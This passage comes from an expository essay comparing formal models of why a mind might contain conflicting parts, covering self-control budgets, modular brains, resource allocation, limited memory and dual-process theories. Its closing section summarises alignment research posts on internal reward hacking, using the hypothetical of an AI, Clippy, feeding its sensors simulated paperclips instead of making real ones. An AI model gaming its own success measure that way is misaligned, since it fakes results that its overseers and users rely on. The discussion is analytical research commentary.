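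This person eats salad at home and steak at a steakhouse, and would have been happier staying at home. If the estimate for steak were 0.5, the person would choose salad in both places but would still be worse off by 0.25 at the steakhouse. So avoiding a temptation can make sense even for someone who is certain to resist it.

Samuelson and Swinkels call this "internal conflict", but they use the term differently from Livnat and Pippenger. In their model, one utility function ranks all the outcomes in the table, and no second component ranks them in the opposite order. The preference between steak and salad reverses only if we ignore whether the steak is in sight. The model derives temptation and a gap between what a person wants and what evolution favours, but it doesn't divide the person into agents.

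### A bias and a budget

*The Evolution of Self-Control in the Brain* (Jimenez-Gomez, 2023) models the person as divided to explain why people have limited self-control. It uses what economists call a principal-agent model, in which a principal sets the terms for an agent who has information the principal lacks. The principal here is the person's genes.

A person has *K* opportunities to break a social norm. In case *i*, cheating brings fitness *cᵢ* and respecting the norm brings *nᵢ*. The mind has an automatic part, System 1, which perceives only *cᵢ* because norms change too fast for genes to encode them. It also has a deliberate part, System 2, which perceives only *nᵢ* because *cᵢ* may depend on hormones and other signals outside awareness. System 2 exerts an amount of self-control *mᵢ*, and in the simplest version System 1 uses *mᵢ* as its estimate of *nᵢ*. System 1 then respects the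 norm if *mᵢ* is greater than *cᵢ* and cheats otherwise.

Every choice would be right if *mᵢ* always equalled *nᵢ*. The genes can bring this about by setting the utility *v*(*nᵢ*) that System 2 gets when the person respects the norm (it gets 0 for cheating) and a budget *B* that the average of the *mᵢ* can't exceed.

Let *F*(*m*) be the probability that *c* is below *m*, and let *f* be its density (the rate at which *F* rises). System 2 then maximises the sum of *F*(*mᵢ*)*v*(*nᵢ*) within the budget. When it has divided its self-control in the best way, a little more would be worth the same amount, λ, in every case:

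$$f(m_i)\,v(n_i) = \lambda.$$

If the genes set *v*(*n*) = 1/*f*(*n*), then *mᵢ* = *nᵢ* satisfies this condition with λ = 1. These amounts stay within System 2's budget on average if *B* is the long-run average of *n*. That bias and that budget are Jimenez-Gomez's main result.

The formula is simple when *c* has an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Then *f*(*c*) = e⁻ᶜ, so the best utility is *v*(*n*) = eⁿ. The condition becomes e^(*nᵢ* − *mᵢ*) = λ, which means that every *mᵢ* misses *nᵢ* by the same amount. The budget determines that amount:

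$$m_i = n_i + (B - \bar n),$$

where $\bar n$ is the average of the *nᵢ* that the person actually meets, and no *mᵢ* would be negative. With two choices, where *n* is 0.5 and 2.5, and a budget of 1, the amounts of self-control are 0 and 2. Over a long series of choices, $\bar n$ approaches *B* and the error shrinks.

The model needs the budget because System 2 gains only when the person respects the norm. Without a budget, System 2 would do best by exerting as much self-control as possible every time, so System 1 would learn nothing about *n*. Jimenez-Gomez compares the budget to a limit on the number of A grades a generous teacher can award, which gives the teacher a reason to save the A's for the best students.

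### How good is the outcome?

Jimenez-Gomez calls the outcome asymptotically optimal, meaning it approaches the best possible as *K* grows. The formal definition requires the probability that all *K* choices are right to approach 1. The exponential example doesn't meet that standard. If *n* has the same distribution as *c*, the person makes about 4 wrong choices in a series of 100 and about 40 in a series of 10,000, so a long series almost certainly contains some mistakes.

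The mistakes become rarer, falling from about 4% of choices to 0.4%, and occur only when cheating and respecting the norm are nearly equal in value. The average fitness lost per choice falls from about 0.0025 to 0.000025 and approaches zero. The design's average performance is therefore asymptotically optimal, although it still gets some choices wrong.

Whenever cheating would bring more fitness than respecting the norm, System 1 prefers cheating and System 2 prefers respecting the norm. Jimenez-Gomez derives this conflict rather than assuming it, because System 2's utility is whichever one best serves the genes.

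Besides private information, the result requires Jimenez-Gomez's assumption that System 2's utility can't depend on *c*. Suppose instead that both systems had fitness as their goal, but System 2 still couldn't perceive *c*. Raising *m* slightly would change the outcome only when *c* was almost equal to *m*, and the person would then gain *n* − *m*. System 2 would therefore do best by setting *m* = *n*, and System 1 would make every choice correctly, without a budget or any conflict. The conflict thus depends on limits on both what a part can perceive and what its goal can refer to.

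The closest goal the assumption allows is *n* minus the average of *c*. With that goal and no budget, System 2 in the exponential example would exert unlimited self-control when *n* was above 1 and none when it was below. The average fitness per choice would be about 1.37, out of a maximum of 1.5. An apparently unbiased goal does worse here because it does not use System 1's knowledge of *c*.

Jimenez-Gomez supports the assumption with evidence that brain areas don't share all their information, and cites Livnat and Pippenger for the idea that conflicting modules might be the best design for complex tasks. Their result makes such a design more plausible, but it isn't evidence for this particular division of knowledge and goals. The self-control budget also lacks firm support. Some experiments found that using self-control on one task leaves less for the next, but several attempts to repeat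 them failed. Jimenez-Gomez says the debate is still open.

### Disagreement that does little harm

Parts of a brain can also disagree because natural selection does little to prevent it. In the working paper *Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures*, Bisin and Iantchev (2010) compared two designs for a brain with three modules. In the unitary design, all the modules are directly connected, so a harmful mutation in any of them affects behaviour. In the modular hierarchical design, two advisory modules each recommend an action, and a third module picks the recommendation closer to its own preferred action.

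Suppose noon is the best time to forage, and all three modules of an animal with the second design favour noon. If a mutation makes one advising module recommend dusk, the third module still picks noon, so the animal forages at the right time. Bisin and Iantchev proved that a population with this design grows faster in the long run than one with a unitary design, even if the environment never changes and both designs use the same amount of energy.

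In a numerical example with an unchanging environment, 63% of the population ended up with conflicting modules, although almost every animal took the best action. Conflict was common because it was harmless. The design was advantageous because it resisted mutations, and conflict was a by-product.

Bisin and Iantchev argue that conflict becomes useful when the environment changes in ways the brain can't detect. Suppose dusk becomes the better time to forage. An animal that already has one adviser for dusk will switch if its third module changes, while an animal whose modules all favour noon needs a change in an adviser as well. In the numerical example, when the environment switched back and forth every generation, the share of animals with internal conflict rose to 78%, and between 45% and 90% of the population took the wrong action in each generation.

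They interpret internal conflict as a way of spreading the population's bets, but they prove only that no single type takes over while the environment keeps changing. Variety alone doesn't make a population grow faster. Suppose noon foragers multiply by 1.5 in one generation and by 0.5 in the next, and dusk foragers do the reverse. Each type shrinks to 0.75 of its original size over the two generations, and so does an equal mixture of the two. A mixture can do better only if some offspring differ from their parents, and in their numerical example the chance of a mutation was only 1 in 10,000 per generation.

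In this model too, the conflict is a difference in recommendations. Both modules could serve the same goal, with one of them suited to conditions that no longer hold. The model derives disagreement between the modules without giving them opposed objectives.

### Selfish systems and a fixed supply

Other models assume opposed goals. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2014), in *Resource allocation in the brain*, modeled a brain that has to perform several tasks at once. A coordinator divides a fixed supply of resources among the systems that perform the tasks. Each system's only goal is to perform its own task well, and some have private information about how much they need.

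To see the difficulty, suppose the coordinator has 10 units. A routine task, such as lifting an object, is known to need all 10. Two mental tasks each need anything from 0 to 10, with all amounts equally likely, and only the system responsible for a mental task has information about how much that task needs. A shortfall of *z* units causes a loss of *z*²/2, so each further missing unit adds a loss roughly equal to the shortfall.

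If the coordinator knew that the mental tasks needed 5 and 8, it would spread the shortage equally. The three needs add up to 23, which is 13 more than the supply, so each task would get 4.33 units less than it needed, and the first mental task would receive 0.67. But if the coordinator relied on requests, a selfish system would have a reason to exaggerate. If the first system asked for 10, the apparent shortage would be 18, or 6 for each task, and the system would receive 4 instead of 0.67.

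Alonso and colleagues proved that the best rule that removes this incentive is to give each system what it requests, up to a cap that depends only on the other system's request. A system gains nothing by exaggerating, because its own request can't raise its cap.

To find the cap, suppose that the first system asks for *r* units and gets them, and call the second system's cap *y*. The cap matters only if the second system needs more than *y*. Its need then averages halfway between *y* and 10, so its average shortfall is (10 − *y*)/2. The routine task gets the remaining 10 − *r* − *y* units, which leaves it short by *r* + *y*. The coordinator does best when an extra unit would be equally valuable in either place:

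$$\frac{10-y}{2} = r + y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad y = \frac{10-2r}{3}.$$

A system's cap is 3.33 units if the other system asks for nothing and 2 units if the other asks for 2. The cap falls no further, because when both systems need more than 2 units, each is capped at 2. Each system is therefore guaranteed up to 2 units. The table lists the routine task's share last.

| Needs of the mental tasks | Shares if the coordinator knows the needs | Shares with caps |
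|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | 0, 4, 6 | 1, 2.67, 6.33 |
| 5 and 8 | 0.67, 3.67, 5.67 | 2, 2, 6 |

The caps meet a small need in full, but they treat needs of 5 and 8 alike. In the second row, the total cost is 30.5 with caps and 28.2 if the coordinator knows the needs. The rule works without the systems announcing anything, because each can use resources until it has enough or the coordinator stops supplying it.

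Alonso and colleagues justify the selfish goals by noting that neurons respond only to particular features of a task, but specialised neurons in a cooperative brain would too. If the systems shared the goal of reducing the total cost, they would report their needs honestly, and the coordinator could reduce it to 28.2. Alonso and colleagues draw this contrast with team theory themselves, and attribute their model's losses to self-interest.

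The model therefore assumes conflict, and this conflict makes the brain perform worse. It does so because the systems' needs are private information. A coordinator that knew every need could impose the best shares whatever the systems' goals were. The model does derive when a single system should handle both mental tasks. One system is more efficient when the tasks are relatively unimportant, and separate systems are better otherwise.

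### Two selves who share what they buy

Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025), in *Allocation among multiple selves*, assume that a person's selves have opposed goals but no private information. An executive called Ego divides the person's income between an impulsive self, Hot, and a more far-sighted self, Cold. Hot and Cold then each buy a temptation good, such as chocolate, or an ordinary good. They share a body, so both benefit from everything either one buys.

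In the main example, Hot would like the person to spend 70% of the income on chocolate, and Cold would like 40%. Suppose Ego gives each of them half the income. Hot spends its whole half on chocolate, which brings chocolate to 50% of the income. That is more than Cold would like, so Cold buys none. Each self buys only one good, although each would buy both if it controlled all the money.

The same thing happens whenever Cold's share is between 30% and 60%. Liu and colleagues proved that an Ego maximising a weighted average of the two selves' utilities always chooses a share in this range. If the weights are equal and chocolate costs twice as much as the ordinary good, Ego gives Cold about 46%.

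A modest difference in taste can therefore produce complete specialisation. Both selves would want more chocolate if it took only 10% of spending, and both would want less if it took 90%. One wants more and the other less only when the share is between 40% and 70%. Yet an observer who saw Cold buy no chocolate might wrongly conclude that Cold disliked it.

Ego can produce any total in that disputed range by changing the shares, so the conflict leaves Ego no worse off by its own standard. A single self whose utility was the same weighted average would make identical purchases. Liu and colleagues point out that if Ego cared directly about the purchases and could make them itself, the model would reduce to the usual one of a unified person. They keep the selves separate because they assume that Ego can act only by allocating resources. The model does not explain why a brain should have an executive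 with that restriction, or why Hot and Cold should have different tastes.

### Limited computation and limited information

The models differ in how much of the conflict they derive.

| Model | Limit | Parts | Best design | Is conflict a result or a premise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson and Swinkels | One rule for reading all signals | One decision-maker | Pleasure in means, and discomfort at refusing what is in sight | Temptation is a result, but no components oppose each other |
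| Jimenez-Gomez | System 2 can't perceive the gain from cheating or have a goal that depends on it | Two systems | A biased goal and a budget | Result, given the limit on goals |
| Bisin and Iantchev | Harmful mutations and undetectable changes | Two advisers and a module that chooses | Loosely connected modules | Disagreement is a result, but opposed goals are not |
| Alonso and colleagues | A fixed supply and private needs | A coordinator and selfish systems | A cap that falls with the other system's request | Premise |
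| Liu and colleagues | The executive can only divide resources | An executive and two selves | Shares that make each self specialise | Premise |

Most economic models of the divided mind limit information. None limits computation as Livnat and Pippenger did, by capping the complexity of a circuit. A part of the mind has limited information if the signals it receives don't determine the best response, and limited computation if they do but it can't work that response out. More time or more gates would help with limited computation but wouldn't supply missing information.

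A model can replace a limit on computation with a limit on information, or the reverse, if both lead to the same best design. In the food-and-danger examples, a part that sensed only food had limited information, while a comparator that received both readings but could test only one had limited computation. The best design with two such parts earned 9/16 under either limit, so a model of one limit predicts behaviour under the other.

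However, the two limits often permit different behaviour. Suppose one part receives only five of ten yes/no facts but has unlimited computation. It can work out whether an odd number of those five are true, which takes more than nine AND, OR and NOT gates. A second part that receives all ten facts but has only nine gates can't do this, though it can detect whether at least one of the ten is true. The first part can't, because it doesn't receive the other five facts. A model that replaced one part with the other would get the best design wrong.

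Samuelson and Swinkels' limit is hard to classify. The single rule for reading all signals looks like a limit on computation, and they mention that extra brainpower takes a lot of resources. But they regard the lack of built-in knowledge as more important. A bigger brain wouldn't by itself know how often famine follows a run of good years.

Private information also gives a selfish part something to misreport. A part that only computes badly has no private information, because another part with the same inputs could check its answer. So a model that represents limited computation as private information, and also gives the parts selfish goals, can introduce strategic behaviour that the original problem didn't contain. This doesn't happen when the parts share goals, as in the version of Jimenez-Gomez's model where System 2 reports *n* truthfully.

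Information can nevertheless be private because physical resources are limited. In an earlier version of *Resource Allocation in the Brain*, Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2011) argued that neural connections are scarce and use a lot of energy, so brain areas can't share everything they detect. Private information is then a reasonable way to represent limited wiring. But if evolution can determine where the connections go, it can also determine which facts each area receives. Their model takes the brain's architecture as given, so it can't show that the best brain would divide its information in that way.

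## Which resource limits produce conflict, and which do not?

A brain can run short of gates, wiring, memory and time as well as information. These shortages have different effects, which are easiest to compare by starting with a brain that has enough of each resource.

### With no limit, division can tie but not win

If a brain had unlimited elements, memory, connections and time, and using them did not reduce its payoff, no design with conflicting parts could do better than the best single table listing a response for each state. Whatever conflict occurs inside a divided design, the animal ends up with some response in each state, and a table of those responses would produce the same behaviour and the same payoff. If the conflict has a random outcome, the design's average payoff is an average over several such tables, and at least one of them has a payoff at least as high as that average.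 An animal that learns from its past needs a longer table, with a response for every possible history, but the argument is the same.

This doesn't rule out divided designs. In the food-and-danger example, the divided five-element circuit and a single element that compares the two readings both achieve the maximum. If using more elements or time carries no penalty, selection favors neither design.

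The argument assumes that the payoff depends only on what the animal does. It might fail if rivals could inspect the brain and treated a divided one differently. It also assumes that the single table can use everything that any part senses. If the parts can't pool their information, the brain has a limit on communication, which can favour separate votes, as in the example with one-bit messages.

A divided design can therefore be strictly better only if something is scarce. Scarcity doesn't always favour division, though.

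### Too few gates

There are 16 kinds of two-input gate, one for each function of two yes/no signals. In a circuit with ten inputs and *s* gates, each of a gate's two signals can come from at most 10 + *s* places. The number of circuits is therefore at most

$$\big(16\,(10+s)^2\big)^s.$$

There are at most 82,944⁶², or about 2¹⁰¹³, circuits with 62 gates. Smaller circuits add no further functions, because we can always lengthen one with gates that pass on its response. But there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions of ten yes/no facts, so fewer than one in 1,900 has a circuit of 62 gates or fewer, and the rest need at least 63.

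No function of ten facts needs more than 1,021 gates. We can split any such function into two functions of nine facts, one for when the first fact is true and one for when it is false, and use three gates to choose between their results. If we keep splitting until only two facts are left, each piece needs at most one gate, so the total is at most 2¹⁰ − 3 = 1,021. A cap of 1,021 gates therefore has no effect, while a cap of 62 puts more than 99.9% of functions out of reach.

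We cannot tell from the count whether the best remaining circuit contains opposed parts or just makes mistakes.

An animal with too few gates can make mistakes. Suppose ten facts are each true half the time, independently of the others. Foraging is right when an odd number of them are true, and hiding is right otherwise. The animal earns 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. Nine two-input gates are enough to get every response right, if each outputs "yes" when exactly one of its inputs is "yes". With eight gates, the response can depend on at most nine facts. An ignored fact is equally likely to make the total odd or even, so the animal is right only half the time. It would do equally well by always hiding, which needs no gates.

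Losing one gate halves this animal's payoff but doesn't make a second part useful. By contrast, in the three-element circuit for food and danger, a crude assessment of food has value by itself, and a crude assessment of danger adds to that value. A size limit favours separate assessments only in tasks where partial answers have some value. The counting argument applies equally to all functions, so it can't identify those tasks. Livnat and Pippenger's theorem was needed to show that an optimal circuit can contain conflict.

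### Expensive wiring

Long connections in a brain take up space and use energy. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) simulated the evolution of neural networks under pressure to limit them. Each network received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right. In the main task, it had to report whether both halves contained an object, defined as any of a set of patterns.

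One version of the simulation selected networks only for accuracy, while the other also favoured networks with less wiring. The networks selected for less wiring became much more modular, often with a separate module for each half of the view. They also adapted to new tasks in fewer generations.

Penalizing connections has this effect because a divided network needs fewer of them. Eight units that each receive signals from all eight pixels need 64 connections. If four units receive signals only from the left half and four only from the right, they need 32. The task allows this division because detecting an object on the left requires no information about the right.

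The simulation had only one objective, which selection applied to the whole network, but we could still attribute private objectives to the modules. Suppose a wrong "yes" scores −1, a right "yes" scores 1, and a "no" scores 0. The left module's output matters only when there is an object on the right. A "yes" is then worth 1 if there is also an object on the left and −1 if there isn't. By the method applied earlier to the food and danger comparators, the left module's objective is a "yes" whenever its own half contains an object, and the right module's objective is the same for its half. These objectives conflict when only one half contains an object.

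Few people would call this a conflict, because each module answers half of a question and the network needs both answers. The method finds opposed objectives even when the parts divide the work perfectly and the whole makes no mistakes, so finding them does not by itself show conflict. The simulations are good evidence that a penalty on wiring can produce modularity, but they add no evidence that it produces opposed goals.

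### Limited memory

Economists and computer scientists often study limited memory using a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes how the economist Andrea Wilson used one to model a decision like a juror's. In her model, the world is either good or bad and never changes. The automaton receives a long series of signals, and the probability of each signal depends on whether the world is good or bad. The series ends at a random time, and the automaton must then make one decision.

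With unlimited memory, the best method is to count every type of signal. An automaton with only *N* internal conditions can't do that. Wilson worked out the best such automaton for when the series of signals is usually long. Its conditions form a line from 0 to *N* − 1, and it responds to only two types of signal, the strongest evidence for good and the strongest for bad. The first can move it one place to the left, towards "good", and the second one place to the right. It rarely leaves either end of the line once it gets there.

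Two such automata can receive the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. Suppose each has five places, one starts at place 1 and the other at place 2, and the world is in fact bad. The first few signals favour "good", so the automata move to places 0 and 1. Later signals favour "bad". The automaton at place 0 stays there, because the end of the line is hard to leave, and decides that the world is good. The other moves to place 4 and decides that the world is bad. With unlimited memory, the order of the signals would make no difference.

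Psychologists call this pattern belief polarization when they observe it in people. Here the two automata disagree with each other, but neither has an internal conflict, because each is at one place on its line at any moment and has no competing parts.

Wilson's search allowed divided memories. For example, an automaton with 12 conditions can work as two memories, one with three conditions and one with four, because together they have 3 × 4 combinations. But her automaton has to track only one fact about the world, so a second memory would have nothing separate to record. In a task with two changing quantities, two separate records might be the best use of limited memory. Her result therefore shows only that limited memory can cause bias without division.

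Halpern and colleagues also studied a changing world. In each round, the automaton chooses between a safe action that yields nothing and a risky one that yields 1 if the world is good and −1 if it is bad. It receives signals only when it takes the risky action. The world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching between good and bad each round. It is good half the time, so even an automaton that always knew the world's state would average only 0.5 per round.

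In their design, the automaton takes the safe action at one end of its line, but occasionally tries the risky one again. Elsewhere it takes the risky action, and good or bad signals move it up or down the line. It averaged more than 0.4 with five conditions and more than 0.15 with two. An automaton that always repeats the same action, or picks at random, averages 0. Halpern and colleagues proved that such designs come as close as we like to the best possible average as memory grows, provided that the world changes rarely enough.

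The study didn't find the best automaton of each size, so a divided one might do better in a small memory. Still, a simple device with a single record got most of the benefit of extra memory. It also behaved somewhat like people in experiments, who tend to continue with what they are doing, sometimes try the other option, and react to surprises.

### A price on evidence

A penalty for reading each piece of evidence can cause a similar bias even if memory is unlimited. In another model that Halpern and colleagues describe, someone has to guess whether a hidden number is 0 or 1. Each signal about the number has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. A right guess adds 1 to the person's score, and reading each signal subtracts *c*.

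Suppose each signal is right 70% of the time, reading one lowers the reader's payoff by 0.02, and the reader decides in advance how many to read and then follows the majority.

| Signals read | Chance of a right guess | Payoff after the cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.724 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.737 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.734 |

The reader does best by stopping after five signals. If three of those five favour 0, it guesses 0, even if the next ninety-five all favour 1. This behaviour comes from a single objective and a penalty for reading more signals. The model contains no stubbornness and no part that wants the answer to be 0, though an observer might infer one or the other.

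### The cost of choosing how to think

Dual-process theories in psychology divide thinking into a fast, error-prone system and a slow, accurate one. In many accounts the two compete, as when impulse and deliberation favor different actions. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked how many systems a mind with limited computation should have. They use "metareasoning" to mean deciding how to think, which is harder when there are more systems to choose from.

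Their question applies to any set of methods for the same job. In the invented example below, a fast method is right 60% of the time and has no penalty, a middle one is right 80% of the time and has a penalty of 0.7, and a slow one is always right and has a penalty of 2. A right answer is equally likely to be worth 1, 5 or 20. The table lists the average value of each method's answers minus its penalty.

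| Value of a right answer | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 20 | 12 | 15.3 | 18 |

The best single method is the slow one, which averages 6.67. The best pair is the fast and slow methods, which average 7.2 if the mind picks the right one each time. Having all three raises the average only to 7.3. If choosing takes 0.2 off the average for each method after the first, two methods are best. If it takes off 0.6, one is best, and if it takes off 0.05, all three are best. But if every right answer were worth 20, the mind would need only the slow method, however little choosing took off the average.

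Milli and colleagues studied the trade-off in one-off choices between two options and in planning over several steps. They found that the best number of systems depends on how variable the environment is and how much computation metareasoning takes. When two systems were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate. In *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021) developed the argument and found a plausible range of conditions in which the best pair is one system that deliberates and one that doesn't deliberate at all.

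Choosing between systems has drawbacks even if the mind learns by trial and error which one works in each kind of situation, rather than consciously reasoning about which to use. Milli and colleagues point out that learning takes longer when there are more systems to try, and that poor choices along the way can be harmful.

These results explain why a mind might contain two systems that give different answers to the same question. A person who uses the fast system on Monday and the slow one on Tuesday may seem inconsistent, but Milli and colleagues argue that such inconsistency can come from a rational use of limited resources. Both systems serve the same objective, so when their answers differ, at least one has usually made a mistake, as with the mail sorter's procedures. For the kinds of task they cover, the models are strong evidence that the time or computation that choosing takes can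 favour specialised systems, but the systems in them don't have opposed goals.

### When one objective looks like two

People often feel internal conflict most sharply when they have to override an impulse. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, start with the same puzzle as Livnat and Pippenger. They argue that the brain has to optimize its decision process as well as its actions, and that careful thought takes up resources it could use for something else.

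A common laboratory test of self-control measures how long people will keep a hand in icy water. The default response is to pull the hand out, but keeping it in may earn a payment. To do so, a person must repeatedly override the default, which occupies attention and working memory. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the payment and on what else the person could do with those resources.

The general form of this trade-off appears in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020). If *c* is a computation and *a* an action, the best computation is the one that maximises

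$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_{p_c(x \mid a)}[u(x)] - \mathrm{cost}(c).$$

Here *x* is an outcome, *u(x)* is its utility, and *p_c(x | a)* is the probability that the computation assigns to that outcome after action *a*. The first term is the value of the action that looks best after thinking, the second is the penalty for thinking, and together they form the only quantity to maximise.

Boureau and colleagues usually measure the cost as an opportunity cost, the reward a person gives up by not doing something else. The average reward available per second is a rough estimate of it. Suppose a habitual response earns 2 in one second and a controlled response earns 5 in three seconds. If the person could otherwise earn 1 per second, the controlled response is worth 5 − 3 = 2 after this cost and the habit 2 − 1 = 1. If the person could otherwise earn 2 per second, the controlled response is worth 5 − 6 =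 −1 and the habit 2 − 2 = 0, so the habit is better.

The same person should therefore exert more self-control in the first situation than in the second. An observer might think an impulsive part of the mind had won in the second situation, although the person's goals and abilities were unchanged.

Working out the exact benefit of control would itself take thought, and so would deciding whether to work that out. To avoid this regress, Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain uses quick estimates of two quantities, average reward and controllability. Controllability is how much better the best action is than an average or random one. When all the options are about equally good, careful choice brings little benefit. In their account, the net benefit of control is roughly controllability minus average reward.

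Some experiments fit this account. People avoid mental work less when it pays more, and they divide their time between a demanding paid task and an easy unpaid one much as economists would predict from the wage. These findings show that the brain responds to incentives, but two selfish systems bargaining with each other might respond the same way. Boureau and colleagues also take from earlier work the idea that the brain has at least two decision controllers, such as habit and deliberation. They explain which controller a brain should use, but not why it has more than one.

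By contrast, *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) gives the automatic system, System 1, a separate objective, which is to minimise the mental effort of choosing. Options that are familiar or stand out take less effort to choose. System 2 sometimes overrides System 1. In a simple version of the model, which is quadratic, choosing option *x* with probability ρ takes effort ρ²/*w*, where *w* measures how much the option stands out. If a cake has *w* = 3 and an apple has *w* = 1, System 1 minimises total effort by choosing the cake 75% of the time, regardless of how much the person values each. If System 2 ranks the apple higher, the two systems can conflict. System 1's objective is an assumption suggested by the psychology, so the conflict is built into the model from the start.

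In Boureau and colleagues' account, the brain subtracts the effort of thinking from the value of a better decision. In the dual-system model, one part of the brain optimizes ease of choice instead of the value of the options. A limit on thinking justifies subtracting effort, but doesn't by itself explain why any part of the brain should ignore the options' value.

### Mixing skills that pull in opposite directions

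A single objective can also control several skills at once. Rossi, Centorrino and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Policy Composition from Free Energy Minimization*, developed a model called GateMod, in which each skill is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action. The brain mixes the skills, and their weights, *w*, are the ones that minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) - \varepsilon H(w).$$

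The first term measures how far the mixture's behaviour, *p*, differs from a reference behaviour, *q*, which can represent a goal or a prediction. The second term rewards spreading the weight over several skills, and ε sets the strength of this reward.

A bird might have one skill that turns left 90% of the time and another that turns right 90% of the time. If the reference behaviour is to turn left 70% of the time and ε is 0, the best weights are 75% on the first skill and 25% on the second, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. As ε grows, the weights move towards 50% each.

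The two skills favour opposite directions, but neither has a goal of its own. The only objective is defined for the mixture of skills, and it is convex, so a process that keeps improving the weights can't get stuck at a poor set of weights. Rossi and colleagues designed such a process and a neural circuit that could carry it out. They applied the model to flocking and to people's choices between uncertain rewards, where it matched or outperformed established models.

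GateMod's objective doesn't penalize computation, so the model isn't evidence that scarce computation causes anything. But with a single objective, it produces opposite tendencies in one brain and a mechanism that settles how much influence each one has, which is also what we would expect to see if the brain contained rival agents.

### Short descriptions and quick answers

A brain may need to keep the description of its own behaviour short. In *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024) propose that this is why a simple process so often operates beside a complex one. An agent with both processes can describe its behaviour more briefly, which helps it adapt.

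A second process could shorten the description of how to respond in each situation. Suppose ten yes/no facts define 1,024 possible states, with two possible responses in each. Listing every response takes 1,024 bits. If one habit is right in all but ten states, the description needs only the habit and a list of the exceptions. Identifying each exception takes ten bits, so the list takes about 100 bits. A simple process can then carry out the habit while a more complex one handles the exceptions.

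The two processes favour different responses in the ten exceptional states, where a person might feel a pull towards the habit. But the exceptions exist to correct the habit, and both processes serve the same overall aim. Moskovitz and colleagues applied one model to findings about executive control, learning from reward, and judgement. That breadth is evidence that compression can account for many dual-process effects, though other two-process models may explain the same findings.

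Time is a different constraint because gates can work in parallel. A circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the response, determines how long the circuit takes. To check whether ten facts are all true, a circuit can join nine AND gates in a chain, with a depth of 9, or arrange them as a tree, with a depth of 4. A tight deadline therefore favours the tree, which uses the same number of gates. The deadline produces parallel parts only in the sense that several gates work at once.

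Some writers on AI alignment conjecture that a deadline could favour something closer to agents, in brains or in trained neural networks. Suppose an animal hears something approach six time steps before it has to act. The thing is equally likely to be a rival, which the animal should fight, or a predator, which it should flee, and the animal learns which it is only two steps before the deadline. Planning either response takes four steps, so a single planner has to prepare one before it knows which is needed, and will be right half the time. Two planners can prepare both responses in parallel, and a switch can choose the right one when the animal learns what is approaching.

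Having two planners is clearly an advantage in this example, but they don't need to oppose each other. One works out how best to fight if the animal has to, and the other works out how best to flee. They would conflict only if each also tried to get its own plan chosen, and they have no reason to when a switch selects the plan based on what the animal identifies the intruder as.

A related conjecture is that a limit on total complexity favours several small agents, each with its own goal, and an overseer that switches between them. A few small circuits may be easier to build, or to find by learning, than one large circuit that handles every goal perfectly. This could be true when the goals need very different skills. When they need the same skill, the limit favours sharing one circuit for it. If a planner takes 1,000 gates and each of four goals takes another 50, four separate planning agents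 take 4,200 gates, while one shared planner that switches between the goals takes about 1,200. The shared planner may be slower, because it has to plan for one goal at a time.

Scarce gates therefore favour sharing a planner in the same kind of case where scarce time favours duplicating it. Whether sharing or duplication is better depends on which resource is scarcer and how much the goals have in common. Neither conjecture is supported by a proof or experiment comparable to the results on memory or wiring, and neither explains why the separate planners should have opposed goals.

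### Inconsistent preferences as a safeguard

The online post *irrationality as a defense mechanism for reward hacking*, written at MATS, a research programme in AI alignment, argues more directly for conflict. It addresses the problem that an agent can only measure success through its own internal states. In a standard thought experiment, an AI system called Clippy has the goal of maximising the number of paperclips in the world. If it judges success by what it observes, it could connect its sensors to a simulator that displays endless paperclips, and never make a real one.

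The post calls this internal reward hacking. One explanation for why animals don't do it all the time comes from active inference, a theory in which agents act to make their observations match built-in expectations. Evolution could have selected expectations that keep animals alive. The post calls this explanation incomplete because people are often unsure what they want, and proposes that this uncertainty might protect against internal reward hacking.

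Its example is Alice, who wants to be successful but can only respond to how successful she feels. She avoids applying to a prestigious university because a rejection would hurt. She also wants her friend to think she is successful, and her friend would see not applying as cowardly. This second goal may lead her to apply, which makes her more successful in reality.

The two goals conflict in this example, because they rank applying and not applying in opposite orders. But the benefit doesn't seem to require a conflict between agents. Suppose applying scores 2 on how successful Alice expects to feel and 6 on her friend's opinion, while not applying scores 5 and 1. If she adds the two measures, applying wins by 8 to 6, and she has only one objective, the sum. If she instead picks one of the two goals at random each time, as in one model that the post considers, she applies only half the time.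 Any protection comes from having a second measure that is hard to fool in the same way as the first, so it would disappear if Alice could satisfy her friend by lying about having applied.

The post distinguishes conflict from a simple division of labour. A person who needs the derivative of *f* + *g* can differentiate *f* and *g* separately and add the results, and the parts that do this work need no goals. The author also hypothesises, more contentiously, that parts with goals opposed to the agent's can still help it pursue aims in the outside world, and plans to formalise this idea. In the comments, one reader objects that most people do reward hack themselves, and that those who don't may simply value reality. The author replies that reward hacking is the default, and that the puzzle is why people don't take it to the point of death.

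A follow-up post, *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, describes preferences as competing for a person's attention. In its example, Bob is a vegan who also wants to be a good family member. These preferences rarely conflict, but they do when his family serves him chicken at Christmas. He may keep feeling guilty about whichever preference he goes against, and this may lead him to make up for it later, perhaps by donating to an animal charity or being kinder to his family.

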